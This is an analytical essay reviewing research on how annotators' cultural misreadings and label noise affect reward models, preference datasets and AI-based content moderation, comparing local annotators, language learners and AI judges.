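Researchers have deliberately corrupted preference labels in several experiments to measure the effect. Most of these experiments imitate scattered mistakes, and their results support the prediction that a reward model can tolerate many such mistakes. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that randomising half of the training labels lowered a reward model's score on a standard benchmark from 0.843 to 0.757, and that randomising all of them lowered it to 0.532, close to chance.

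Wu swapped the preferred and rejected responses in randomly chosen pairs from HH-RLHF. With 30% of pairs swapped, the smaller of two reward models still ranked more than 61% of test pairs correctly. Accuracy only records which response scores higher, so it can stay nearly the same while the gap between the two scores shrinks. The average gap halved when about 16% of labels were swapped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. This roughly matches the Bradley-Terry formula, which predicts that halving the gap takes between 15% of labels swapped, for an initial preference of 95%, and 25%, for one just over 50%.

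This may help explain why an earlier study, *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024), found that the trained chatbot's performance can be highly sensitive to noise. Filtering was the most effective remedy, but the study simulated the noise rather than collecting labels from people who had misread a text.

Concentrated errors did much more harm. When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps, the models lost nearly all of the useful signal, but they kept most of it when the swapped pairs were the 30% with the largest gaps. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that real preference errors are also uneven, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. Misreadings of slang would be uneven too. If 70% of annotators misread the 100 pairs in a set of 1,000 that depend on local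 knowledge, but nobody misreads the rest, the average rate of misreading is only 7%. These errors would barely lower an overall accuracy score, yet the reward model could learn the wrong preference on all 100 pairs.

Training methods designed for noisy labels have a similar weakness. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that one such method is robust if fewer than half of the labels are reversed and the error rate is the same throughout the data. The 100 pairs would violate both conditions.

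The Borda result has some experimental support. In a small simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the learned rewards closely followed the Borda count. They also tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher on 3.7% of them, compared with 25.1% for a model trained on both kinds of label. This shows that combining two standards can change which response scores higher, but the annotators were following different instructions, not misunderstanding the text.

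Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. Choosing responses by the low end of the range cut the rate of harmful preferences to 13.4% in the best case, with little loss in judging helpfulness. A wide range could also flag responses on which insiders and outsiders disagree. It would not show who was right, and if nearly all the annotators had misread the text in the same way, the range would be narrow.

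None of these experiments used labels from people who had misread an unfamiliar dialect or reference. A direct test would train one reward model on insiders' labels for pairs containing such language or references and another on outsiders' labels for the same pairs, keep all other training data the same, and check both models against new insider judgments. It would also need to score the culturally specific pairs separately, since an average over all pairs could hide the difference.

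## What preference datasets and reward models show

If outsiders' misreadings have affected real reward models, the errors should be worst where most annotators lacked the relevant knowledge. Finding such cases requires records of which annotators judged which content, and developers have published little about this.

### What developers disclose about annotators

In 2022 OpenAI described the annotators for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They were mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia, according to *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024). The paper adds that most human-written preference datasets since then had lacked such details. The preference data for Meta's Llama 2 Chat, for example, is proprietary.

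Some newer public datasets give more information about how they were annotated. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries or regions, but that total does not show whether the person who judged a prompt about Lagos knew anything about Lagos. Three to five annotators judged each pair, and the dataset keeps the three judgments that agreed most. This probably discards the judgment of an insider who disagrees with four outsiders. Annotators could also search the internet, which should prevent some misreadings.

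Smaller datasets give more specific information about their annotators. *CARE* (2025), which collects preferences on cultural questions, used native speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Japanese. Five of the Japanese annotators were workers who had lived abroad, and all the other annotators were international college students. They know the languages, but the stereotype study *SeeGULL* found that people who live abroad can have different knowledge from people at home. For *IndoPref* (2025), two separate groups of native Indonesian annotators rated the same five responses to each prompt. Both groups are insiders at the national level, so comparing them would show how much insiders' ratings vary but wouldn't reveal what outsiders miss.

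Some preference data has no human annotators. Three of the four chat models that Ryan and colleagues studied learned from preferences supplied by GPT-4. Human annotators could have contributed to any cultural gaps in those preferences only indirectly, through GPT-4's training.

### PRISM and Community Alignment

Two large datasets record where their annotators live. One is *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), for which the researchers recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries. Participants wrote their own prompts and used a slider to score up to four responses from a pool of 21 language models. They received no guidelines on what makes a response good. The researchers asked for some conversations about personal values or controversial subjects, where they expected the most disagreement.

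PRISM participants scored responses in their own conversations, so they knew what the questions meant, even if they asked about something as local as a dispute in their own town. Their scores therefore work somewhat like labels that writers give their own text. But participants did not score each other's conversations, so PRISM cannot show how an outsider would have judged the same responses. The sample is also less varied than the number of countries suggests. *PRISM-X* (2026), a later study that uses the dataset, reports that Britain and the United States supplied 300 participants each, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the whole sample skews White, Western and educated.

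In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) released Community Alignment, a larger dataset that covers fewer countries but includes many people's judgments of the same responses.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 68,371 scored responses | 233,319 comparisons |
| Countries | 75 countries of birth | US, France, Italy, Brazil and India |
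| Language | English | Several languages |
| Shared items | None, since participants wrote their own prompts | 2,582 sets of responses with at least 10 annotators each |
| Written reasons | Feedback on each conversation | Explanations for 44% of choices |

The explanations in Community Alignment could help separate comprehension errors from differences in norms, because an annotator who missed a joke may reveal this when explaining a choice. But they are imperfect evidence, since Wu's experiment with swapped responses showed that people sometimes justify a choice they never made.

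Zhang, Milli and colleagues also ran the survey that comes closest to directly comparing countries. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the same five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice or help with writing, and chose among four responses to each. Professional translators translated the material into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi, so people in all five countries judged the same content.

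Preferences varied widely within every country, with some people leaning towards traditional or religious responses and others towards secular ones. For example, a chatbot could respond to someone struggling with a loss by offering comfort from their faith or by saying that healing takes time. Readers in any of the five countries can understand both replies, so if they choose differently, it is because their norms differ. The survey therefore provides good evidence about values but almost none about misreading.

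It also shows that insiders can only choose among the responses they are given. When 21 language models answered the same prompts, on average only 15% of the sets of four responses included a traditional one, so an annotator who wanted a traditional response usually could not have chosen one. Asking a single model for four responses with diverse values raised the figure to 60%. The same limit probably applies to local knowledge. If both responses treat the Lil Durk lyric as a confession, an insider still has to pick one of them, and that choice adds no information about the song to the reward model's training data.

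### The missing comparison

A non-exhaustive search found no studies in which insiders and outsiders judged the same pairs of AI responses. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compares in-group and out-group annotators, but they labelled emotions in posts.

This gap is serious because error rates from experiments on posts may not carry over to preference pairs. One of the responses may explain the text, so an annotator who has never heard of Lil Durk could look up the song that the response identifies and choose correctly. But a fluent response that gets the reference wrong could mislead someone who would have been unsure about the post alone. Outsiders might therefore make either fewer or more errors on preference pairs than on posts.

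A direct comparison of insiders and outsiders would need several insiders for each pair. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), native Arabic annotators rated the cultural appropriateness of AI responses from 1 to 5. Each of the 50 most disputed responses received both a 1 and a 5, but because the researchers selected these responses for disagreement, they do not show how common such splits are. In a few cases, the researchers could identify a rating as a mistake because it did not fit the annotator's own written reason. A study of insiders and outsiders could use the same check.

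Community Alignment might already support a partial test. Researchers could look for cases where people from several countries judged the same response set and the responses depend on knowledge of one country, then read the explanations for signs of misreading. However, everyday prompts may contain few such cases.

### Uneven gains across dialects and countries

Without a direct comparison, the evidence that outsiders' preferences have distorted AI models is indirect. Ryan and colleagues compared models before and after developers trained them to be chatbots. This training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses, followed by preference tuning.

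One test of English dialects used transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints and the other guesses a secret word. The models read transcripts from American, Indian and Nigerian players, cut off just before the correct guess, and had to name the word. Before chatbot training, the models were right only about 5% to 8% of the time, and their accuracy differed by about one percentage point between dialects. After the training, the gap was as large as 17.1 points.

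Most of the accuracy gap between varieties of English appeared during supervised fine-tuning. In one model based on Mistral 7B, this stage raised accuracy by 29.3 points for American English, 20.3 for Nigerian English and 15.2 for Indian English. Preference tuning changed the scores much less, and in three of the four chat models the preferences came from GPT-4. Misjudged human preferences therefore cannot explain most of the gap. The example responses used in fine-tuning are a more likely cause.

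Pretraining may also have contributed to the gap between dialects by making the original models better at American English. Their accuracy was below 10%, which left little room for the dialects to differ, so the gap may have become visible only once the models could play the game.

The training data also seems to explain results for other languages. Tülu 2's developers meant to fine-tune it in English, but about 13% of the examples turned out to be in other languages, and the model improved in most of the nine languages tested. It got worse at answering questions in Bengali, for which the data contained just 71 examples.

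Ryan and colleagues then compared the models' answers to 245 survey questions with those of people in seven countries. After chatbot training, the models' answers moved closer to American opinion relative to opinion in Jordan, China and Nigeria. Before this training, Llama 2's answers matched Nigerian opinion slightly better than American opinion (by 2.5 points), while Llama 2 Chat's answers matched American opinion better (by 3.5 points). Llama 2 Chat learned from human preferences, but its developer did not release the version between the two training stages, so nobody outside the company can tell which stage caused the shift. The models that learned from GPT-4 shifted in a similar way, which suggests that the shift can occur without an unrepresentative pool of human annotators.

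A reward model can have a strong national bias that the chatbot trained with it does not acquire. Researchers gave the reward model for Starling, a chatbot that learned from GPT-4, 554 opinion questions about countries, such as which has the best flag. Its ranking of countries closely matched how favourably Americans rated them in a 2017 Gallup poll (a correlation of 0.93). The chatbot's own ranking did not match the poll and instead resembled those of other models built on Mistral, probably because preference tuning had included few questions of this kind. On subjects that the training prompts do not cover, the base model seems to influence a chatbot's answers more than the reward model does.

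### African American Language

In *Rejected Dialects* (2025), Mire, Aysola and colleagues tested reward models using 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, a standard test that pairs a better response to each prompt with a worse one. They used software rules to convert the prompts and responses into African American Language (AAL), a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation.

All 17 reward models picked the better response less often after the conversion. The average drop was 4 percentage points, the largest was 7, and 12 of the drops were statistically significant. When the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one reward model scored a refusal higher than a response that revealed the number. It scored the revealing response higher when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

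Annotators who looked down on African American Language (AAL), or did not understand it, may not fully explain why reward models handle it badly. One of the 17 models, the version of Tülu 2 that learned from GPT-4's preferences, also lost a significant 5 points of accuracy on AAL. Mire and colleagues suggest a simpler cause, that preference datasets contain very little AAL. Reward models would then do worse on it even if every annotator had judged perfectly.

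The conversion could also explain part of the drop. When AAL speakers checked one set of the rules on social media texts, they rated the results only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. AAL speakers did not judge the converted pairs, so the study also assumes that the better response stayed better after conversion.

Mire and colleagues found that all 17 reward models scored mainstream English responses higher than versions converted into African American Language (AAL). But when the models scored 2,365 human-written AAL texts, mostly tweets, and mainstream English versions of them, six scored mainstream English higher, nine scored AAL higher, and two showed no significant difference. If the models had learned a general bias against AAL from annotators, most of them should have scored the human-written AAL lower too. The conversion itself may therefore explain some of the lower scores. However, tweets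 without a prompt are unlike the responses that reward models normally score, so this is not a clean test either.

Even when the prompt was in African American Language (AAL), the reward models scored answers in mainstream English higher than answers in AAL. It is unclear whether this is an error. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated an AAL chatbot as less trustworthy, and less suited to its role, than one that used standard English. Only AAL speakers' judgments of natural response pairs could determine which answers the reward models should favour.

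### A benchmark of cultural awareness

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a test with 8,576 prompts in ten languages on cultural knowledge, values, safety and idioms. For each prompt, a reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so random guessing would score 25%. The best model, Qwen3-235B, averaged 76.5%, ranging from 69.9% in Arabic to 83.4% in German. It scored only 71.5% in English, probably because the English questions are harder, as each language has its own set.

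Seven of the ten highest scorers on CARB were general language models prompted to act as judges, rather than models built to output a reward. Reward models also did better, on the whole, in languages with more available data. Both patterns suggest that knowledge from pretraining matters a great deal. CARB does not compare reward models trained on the preferences of cultural insiders with ones trained on those of outsiders, so it cannot show how much annotator mismatch adds to these effects.

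Another of its experiments reveals a shortcut like the one annotators may have taken with "you insect". Some edits to responses about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish-speaking cultures changed the central cultural fact, which should change the score. Others only removed the name of the culture, rephrased the sentence or switched its language. The best reward models responded mainly to the first kind of edit, while the scores of weaker ones changed more with the superficial edits. A reward model could learn this shortcut from annotators who relied on familiar words, but also from any data in which those words usually accompany good responses.

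### Disagreement between Malaysians

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, studied what a project loses by keeping only one winning response per prompt. Twenty Malaysians from several ethnic groups judged responses to 107 prompts about local issues such as religion and language. Three people judged each prompt, and they could accept any number of its three responses. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each accepted by a majority, so keeping only the most popular one would have discarded others that most judges accepted.

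Some of those responses reflect different but reasonable readings of a question. In the paper's example, a chatbot could date Malaysia's independence to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. An annotator may prefer one answer and still understand the other.

However, chance could produce most of the 79%, as with the national differences in CREHate. Participants accepted 65% of the responses they judged. If they had accepted that share at random, each response would have had a 72% chance of majority support, and about 80% of prompts would have had at least two responses with majority support. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that at least some of the discarded responses had merit.

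Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model, so their study does not show how much such a model would lose. The Borda result implies that a response that often comes second can still rank well if the model learns from individual votes rather than majority labels.

Annotator mismatch plays little part in this study because everyone was Malaysian. Some may remain, since the researchers assigned prompts at random. They acknowledge that people from elsewhere in the country may have judged questions about one region or ethnic group.

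### Methods that change the reward model

Researchers have tried to make reward models more culturally aware without first establishing why the models fall short. Zhang, Chen and colleagues propose Think-as-Locals, in which a language model writes culturally specific criteria before choosing a response. During training, the model receives a reward for choosing correctly and another if its criteria made the correct choice more probable.

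*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) starts with a "global" reward model and adapts it to one country. Its method, SCPO, keeps the pairs on which people from that country disagreed with the global model and gives less weight to those with strong disagreement.

*CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trains a new reward model on AI-written scenarios, each built around a social norm from one of 19 cultures. In one German scenario, co-workers give someone a farewell gift. The norm is to open it at once, but general reward models favoured a polite response that suggested opening it later in private.

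| Method | Without it | With it | Closest competitor | Who set the standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think-as-Locals (7-billion-parameter model) | 62.6% | 78.8% | 75.5%, a rival method retrained on comparable data | AI models with reference texts; annotators checked a sample |
| SCPO (OpenAssistant reward model) | 58.6% | 63.4% | 62.1%, ordinary fine-tuning on the country's data | PRISM participants from the same country |
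| CRISP (choosing the best of 16 responses) | 3.60 out of 5 | 3.92 | 3.83, the best general reward model | GPT-5.6 Sol, given the written norm |

The first two rows show how often the reward model picked the right response, and the third shows the average quality of the responses it selected. The gains are much smaller when compared with the closest competitor. The method competing with Think-as-Locals started from the same 7-billion-parameter model, so better training data may account for about 13 of the 16 points gained.

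That data included preferences from *CARE* and *HelpSteer3-Preference*, so the result fits the idea that preferences from people who know a culture help. But it also included pairs that the researchers assembled themselves, and they did not report the effect of the native speakers' preferences separately. To build CARB, the researchers had language models write good responses from a relevant reference text and bad ones from a mismatched text. Three annotators checked 200 items per culture, with over 80% agreement. A high score shows that a reward model can recognise the answer that fits the reference, but local people may prefer a different answer, so the test cannot settle whether native speakers' preferences help.

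SCPO has the most relevant test because it compares the reward model's predictions with the choices of people who live in the country and wrote the prompts. The researchers held back 15% of the participants from each of seven countries, including Chile, South Africa and Israel, and tested whether the reward model could predict their choices. The largest gain was for Mexico, where accuracy was 60.9% with ordinary fine-tuning and 67.7% with an untuned version of SCPO. With a newer reward model, Tülu 3, average accuracy was almost identical, at 62.9% for ordinary fine-tuning and 63.0% for the best version of SCPO. Some of the test groups must be very small, because the researchers included any country with more than 20 participants.

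Even the gain from ordinary fine-tuning may have little to do with culture. Training on a country's own preferences improved the OpenAssistant model by 3.6 points but Tülu 3 by only 0.3. The older model may mainly have learned what people like in the short, often controversial conversations that make up PRISM. Training a model on New Zealanders' preferences and testing it on Chileans would help check this. If it did as well as a model trained on Chileans, nationality would not explain the gain. Everyone in PRISM wrote in English, so the results for Chile and Mexico do not cover preferences about responses in Spanish.

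SCPO's weighting could make it worse at correcting outsiders' misreadings. In its basic form, a pair on which the country's participant and the global model disagree has the weight

W = exp(r₊ − r₋)

where r₊ is the global model's reward for the response that the participant chose and r₋ is its reward for the one they rejected. If the global model scored the chosen response 0.5 lower, the pair keeps 61% of its weight. If it scored the response 3 lower, the pair keeps 5%. Oh and colleagues reason that strong disagreement may signal a careless rating or an extreme view. But a global model that had confidently learned the outsiders' reading of a phrase would also disagree strongly with insiders, and SCPO would then almost ignore their corrections.

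The test of CRISP is the furthest from local judgment. GPT-5.6 Sol scored both the responses used to train the reward model and the test, so part of the gain may come from learning to match GPT-5.6 Sol's scoring. This is less likely to explain the whole gain, because CRISP also raised results from 56.9 to 60.2 on CultureForest, a separate benchmark with its own scoring method.

Two people also scored 100 of the responses, and GPT-5.6 Sol's scores matched theirs about as closely as their scores matched each other. Yuan and colleagues do not state where the two people came from, and both saw the written norm before scoring. Anyone who reads that Germans open gifts at once can tell which response follows the norm, so this check does not require someone from the culture. It also does not test whether the norm is accurate or whether people in Germany would apply it at an office farewell.

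In *DIWALI* (2025), human evaluators from different parts of India and two AI judges scored how well language models had adapted texts to Indian culture. The AI judges scored every model roughly 0.5 to 2.5 points higher than the human evaluators did. The researchers suspect that the AI judges gave too much credit for superficial changes, such as replacing a foreign name with an Indian one. If GPT-5.6 Sol has a similar weakness, a reward model trained on its scores could learn it too, and a test scored by GPT-5.6 Sol would not reveal it.

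## Tests of alternatives: language learners, local organisations and AI judges

A project that has relied on outside annotators can give them dictionaries or machine translations, replace them with people recruited through local organisations, or use an AI judge instead. How well each option works depends on whether the outsiders had trouble with vocabulary, cultural references or local norms.

### Learners with dictionaries

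In *Rethinking Annotation*, Yoo, Putri and colleagues (2022) recruited 36 learners of English, Korean or Indonesian. The learners judged whether a text was positive or negative, decided whether one sentence followed from another, marked names, and found answers to questions in a passage. Some could consult a dictionary, while others saw a machine translation beside the original.

| | Correct out of 10 | Minutes per 10 questions |
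|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 8.53 | 4.1 |
| Learners with dictionaries | 7.72 | 6.9 |
| Learners with translations | 7.31 | 6.5 |

Majority voting made the learners nearly as accurate as the native speakers. Out of 120 questions, the learners' majority got 21.5 wrong on average and the native speakers' majority got 19 wrong. Intermediate learners did about as well as advanced ones, but beginners struggled with the harder questions.

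These tasks required little cultural knowledge, because the answer was usually in the text. The researchers also removed toxic and controversial material, which is most of what moderators deal with. Even so, culturally specific phrases were among the main reasons learners failed on reading passages.

Yoo and colleagues also estimated how well models would perform if trained on language learners' labels. They measured how often learners confused one label with another, then introduced errors at the same rates into a larger dataset. Models trained on this altered dataset reached about 94% of the performance of models trained on the original labels. But this method places the errors at random, whereas real learners would tend to miss the same idioms, and concentrated errors harm a model more.

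A dictionary also doesn't help someone who assumes "clap" in a Chicago tweet means applause and so never looks it up, and an ordinary dictionary would not explain what "junta" implied in wartime Ethiopia. The experiment is good evidence that learners can label plain text in a language with few available native speakers, but it does not show that they could moderate content about a conflict.

### Annotators from local organisations

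Researchers at Meedan, a technology non-profit, instead recruited people who already knew the material. *ALTO* (Zhang, Nyagwencha and colleagues, 2026) presents 3,022 posts in Levantine Arabic, African French and Swahili, labelled for online abuse of women and gender minorities. Civil society organisations in Jordan, West Africa and Kenya ran tiplines where people could forward abuse they had seen. Few tips came in from some regions, so the organisations also drew up keywords for searching X.

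The annotators were native speakers from the regions, and all were women who belonged to the partner organisations or worked for them as consultants. Two annotators labelled the posts in each language. An expert who had worked on gendered disinformation settled their disagreements in consultation with the lead researcher.

In meetings after the first two batches, the group found that the guidelines did not cover men attacked with slurs for women. It decided that such posts concern gender but usually do not count as abuse of women, and annotators relabelled the earlier posts.

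| | Levantine Arabic | African French | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on whether a post concerns gender (alpha) | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Agreement on the broad type of harm (alpha) | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Abusive posts found by the best existing model | 69% | 75% | 47% |
| Abusive posts found by a multilingual model trained on ALTO | 84% | 88% | 82% |
| Other posts about gender that the trained model wrongly flagged | 59% | 79% | 75% |

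Agreement was only moderate, although the annotators shared a language, a region and a gender, and had trained together. With two annotators per language, it is hard to tell whether they misunderstood some posts or had different norms.

The models trained on ALTO found more abuse but also flagged more posts that weren't abusive. Among gender-related posts in Arabic that weren't abusive, existing models had flagged 12% to 21%, and the multilingual model trained on ALTO flagged 59%. In one French post, a woman wrote that a man had taken her for a "go facile", West African slang for a promiscuous woman, and had shot himself in the foot. She was mocking him, but a model trained on ALTO flagged the post. It may have learned to flag words about women, much as annotators may have reacted to "you insect".

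Machine translation was a poor substitute for local knowledge. One English-only model, given the Swahili posts in translation, missed 80% of those that objectified women. Annotators also reviewed 20 translations per language and found that the translations often failed to convey recent slang and veiled abuse.

No outsiders labelled the ALTO posts, so the study cannot show how much the local annotators' knowledge improved the labels. The gains in detection also come partly from how abuse was defined. The researchers trained and tested their models on labels from the same annotators, while the existing models may have been built on a narrower definition.

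The annotators' work was to read abuse aimed at women like themselves. Before they started, a content moderation researcher taught them to recognise signs of trauma and to limit their exposure. The researchers also used software to choose the most informative posts, so annotators labelled only 16% of the 19,136 posts collected. These precautions were sensible, but the main text reports no measure of the annotators' distress. A platform that sends abuse to members of the targeted group for review would benefit from their knowledge, but would also concentrate the harm of reading that abuse on them.

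### Meta's figures for its AI systems

An AI judge would spare people much of this reading. Meta wants AI to handle more than 90% of review for certain kinds of content by the end of 2026, according to a Financial Times report described in The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026). Meta says its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and find 10% more violations.

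Neither figure shows how the systems perform in any particular language. Suppose nine-tenths of the decisions are in languages where AI makes 20% fewer mistakes than people, and the rest are in languages where it makes 50% more. If people are equally accurate in both groups of languages, AI still makes 13% fewer mistakes overall (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.87).

In its March announcement, Meta said that the systems adapt to cultural nuance, but its examples concerned other problems, such as scams, fake celebrity accounts and stolen logins. Software can often recognise these from a suspicious web address or an unusual location. In the most relevant example, sexual solicitation, Meta said the systems caught twice as much as review teams and cut the rate of mistakes by more than 60%. Meta did not break this result down by language either.

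Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. But people produced hundreds of billions of items, and nobody would have considered removing most of them. If the total were 200 billion, 0.1% would be 200 million wrongful removals. The figure also leaves out harmful posts that stayed up.

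The employees who described failures outside English gave no error rates. Harrison Dupré reports that they also described "skeleton teams", some with half their former staff, and said that users now find it harder to get mistakes corrected. The employees may have reasons to defend human jobs, and Meta has reasons to defend its investment in AI. Their account is not a substitute for results by language, but it is a good reason to ask for them.

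The Oversight Board's four co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, made a similar request in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, urging Meta to publish tests from different cultures and conflict zones. They welcomed the prospect of better moderation in languages with little training data, but warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language.

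In October the Board began research for a guide to using language models in moderation, announced in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). It has had confidential access to Meta's system and has asked the public for evidence on less-resourced languages. CyberWell (2026), a non-profit that campaigns against online antisemitism, responded with examples of coded abuse. In one, a juice box emoji stands for Jews because "juice" sounds like "Jews". The emoji appeared in a video of Hitler dancing at Auschwitz, so a system that could interpret the video might recognise the abuse without knowing the code. The same emoji in a comment with no picture would be a harder test.

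### AI judges compared with native annotators

Independent tests could fill some of the gap, but researchers often run them in the wrong languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used AI judges to evaluate text. In 23, researchers checked the judge against people or established answers in at least one language, but one team built a judge for five languages and compared it with human ratings only in English. Of the eight papers with no such check, three covered languages with little training data, including Nepali and Yorùbá.

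Where researchers did test those languages, the results were worse. The review cites one study in which AI judges agreed with people less in Bengali and Odia, and on answers that depended on cultural nuance. In another, GPT-4 tended to give high scores when people disagreed, especially in less-resourced languages.

Much of this evidence is dated. In *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026) tested 17 models from the generation of GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.0 on 5,000 Bangla comments. When GPT-4o Mini was told to annotate as a politician, its agreement with the human labels reached a kappa of only 0.42. Larger models were not reliably better.

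The human labels in this dataset are also open to question. One comment says that a cricket official called Papon should be beaten with shoes and thrown out of the cricket board. The annotators labelled it "violence", but a reader could take it as a figurative insult and choose "offensive". The dataset also has it under "gender", although the comment does not mention gender. Some of the AI judges' apparent errors may therefore be reasonable readings.

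An AI judge can be consistent without agreeing with local people. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), annotators from five African communities and an AI judge marked and categorised passages in AI-generated stories. The judge's choices overlapped heavily from one run to the next, with an average F1 of 0.78, but its F1 against the human annotations was 0.08 in Hausa and 0.07 in isiXhosa.

Much of that gap comes from requiring the judge to mark exactly the same words as the human annotators. When any overlap counted, provided the category was right, F1 rose to 0.46 and 0.41. Part of the problem is also that the annotators disagreed about what to mark. They agreed with each other much less than the judge agreed with itself. Because the judge was more consistent, running it again would mostly repeat its mistakes.

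A newer model made errors that look more like a difference in norms than a failure to understand the text. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic dialects, reports that GPT-5.6 Terra could flag religious discussion of modesty and neutral debate about gender roles as sexist when annotators did not. Some of the disagreement came from the instructions, because a broader definition of sexism produced more false alarms.

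In the same study, English instructions gave better results than Arabic ones in 34 of 40 comparisons, even with models built for Arabic. Meta's reliance on English rules may therefore hinder AI judges less than human moderators, though an English rule that equates "shaheed" with praise would still be wrong.

*Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals* (2026) tested eight open models on hate speech in Singapore, in English, Chinese and Malay. The best, Phi-4, reached 95% accuracy and a kappa of 0.91 in a separate manual check. But agreement between the models reached a kappa of only about 0.42, so an organiser who picked one without local testing could have got very different labels. The researchers decided they could not reliably say how much hate there was, so they mainly compared patterns between groups and languages.

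Platforms also tend to build on the same few models. *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, from the civil society law group ECNL, warns that choices made in training those models affect moderation on many platforms at once. Platforms that use the same model would probably misread the same phrase, whereas separate moderation companies might hire people with different blind spots. Training choices can also include political norms. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, the Oversight Board found that widely used models were less likely to criticise governments that restrict free expression. That test covered what models write, so it only hints at how they would moderate.

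### When the test repeats the mistake

An AI judge trained on outsiders' labels can learn their misreadings, and a test that uses outsiders' labels will count those misreadings as correct. Suppose outsiders misread 20 of the 100 posts in a test because they miss local references. One AI judge, trained on outsiders' labels, matches their labels on 97 posts, including 19 of the 20. Another understands the references and matches insiders' labels on 97 posts, also including 19 of the 20.

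| | Matches outsiders' labels | Matches insiders' labels |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge trained on outsiders' labels | 97 | 79 |
| AI judge that understands the references | 79 | 97 |

A company that used outsiders' labels as its standard would choose the first judge and report that it made 3 mistakes instead of 21.

Meta's system may have this problem. RedUSERS's *Meta quiere moderar el 90% del contenido de sus redes con IA* (2026) reports that Meta replaced Google's Gemini with its own model, trained on human moderators' decisions. If those decisions include the roughly 40 rulings that cleared the Knin cartoon, the model could learn to ignore implied comparisons between Serbs and rats. Reviewers who read the rule the same way would not notice the error.

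Changes in labelling can also affect the rates that Meta publishes. The measured share of Instagram views that involved nudity or sexual activity rose by roughly half in late 2025. Meta attributed this to better reviewer training and changes in how reviewers worked, which altered the labels on its samples. Meta now plans to use AI to help measure how common violations are. If it also uses a similar model to remove posts, violating posts that the model misreads could stay up and be left out of the estimate of what the removals missed.

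Correcting for this after training seems difficult. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* tried three ways of improving hate speech models trained on majority labels, and none restored accuracy on disputed posts. The study concludes that the affected communities need to take part in the labelling.

An AI judge need not repeat the misreadings of the moderators who labelled its training data, because a language model also learns from vast amounts of other text. It may recognise a rapper's lyrics even if none of those moderators did. An organiser could look for such cases by asking insiders to settle the posts on which the AI judge and outside annotators disagree. Insiders would also need to check a random sample of the posts on which the AI judge and the annotators agree, because both may have misread some of them.

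### Comparing the options

The table summarises how far each option can supply what an outsider lacks.

| | Words | References | Norms | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learners with dictionaries or translations | Mostly | Only those they notice and can look up | No | About 60–70% more time than native speakers | A controlled experiment, without toxic posts |
| Annotators from local organisations | Yes | Mostly | Those of the people recruited | Recruitment, training and distress | Better detection, but no comparison with outsiders |
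| AI judges | Well in major languages, less reliably in others | Unpredictable | Those in the training data and instructions | Little per post, plus local testing | Mixed, with few tests of current models |

Some of the methods in earlier sections would work alongside these, although none of them settles whose norms should apply. Dialect routing helps with vocabulary, discussion lets annotators in a group share what they know about references, and Think-as-Locals has an AI judge write out cultural criteria before it decides.

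For a platform with billions of posts, the most practical arrangement is probably to have an AI judge do routine review while local annotators write its tests, explain new terms and decide disputed cases. This would expose fewer people to abuse than having local annotators review everything. Language learners could help with plain material where native speakers are scarce.

The testing would take a lot of annotation. If moderators in one language were wrong about 10% of posts, an AI judge with 13% fewer mistakes would be wrong about 8.7%. If the moderators and the AI judged separate samples, each sample would need nearly 8,000 posts to detect that difference reliably, and ALTO has only about 1,000 per language. At the 100 posts an hour that Tonneau and colleagues assumed, one local annotator would need about 160 hours to check both samples. If three annotators checked every post, it would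 take about 480 hours in total. Meta could afford to do this in dozens of languages, but a small civil society organisation would struggle to pay for it.
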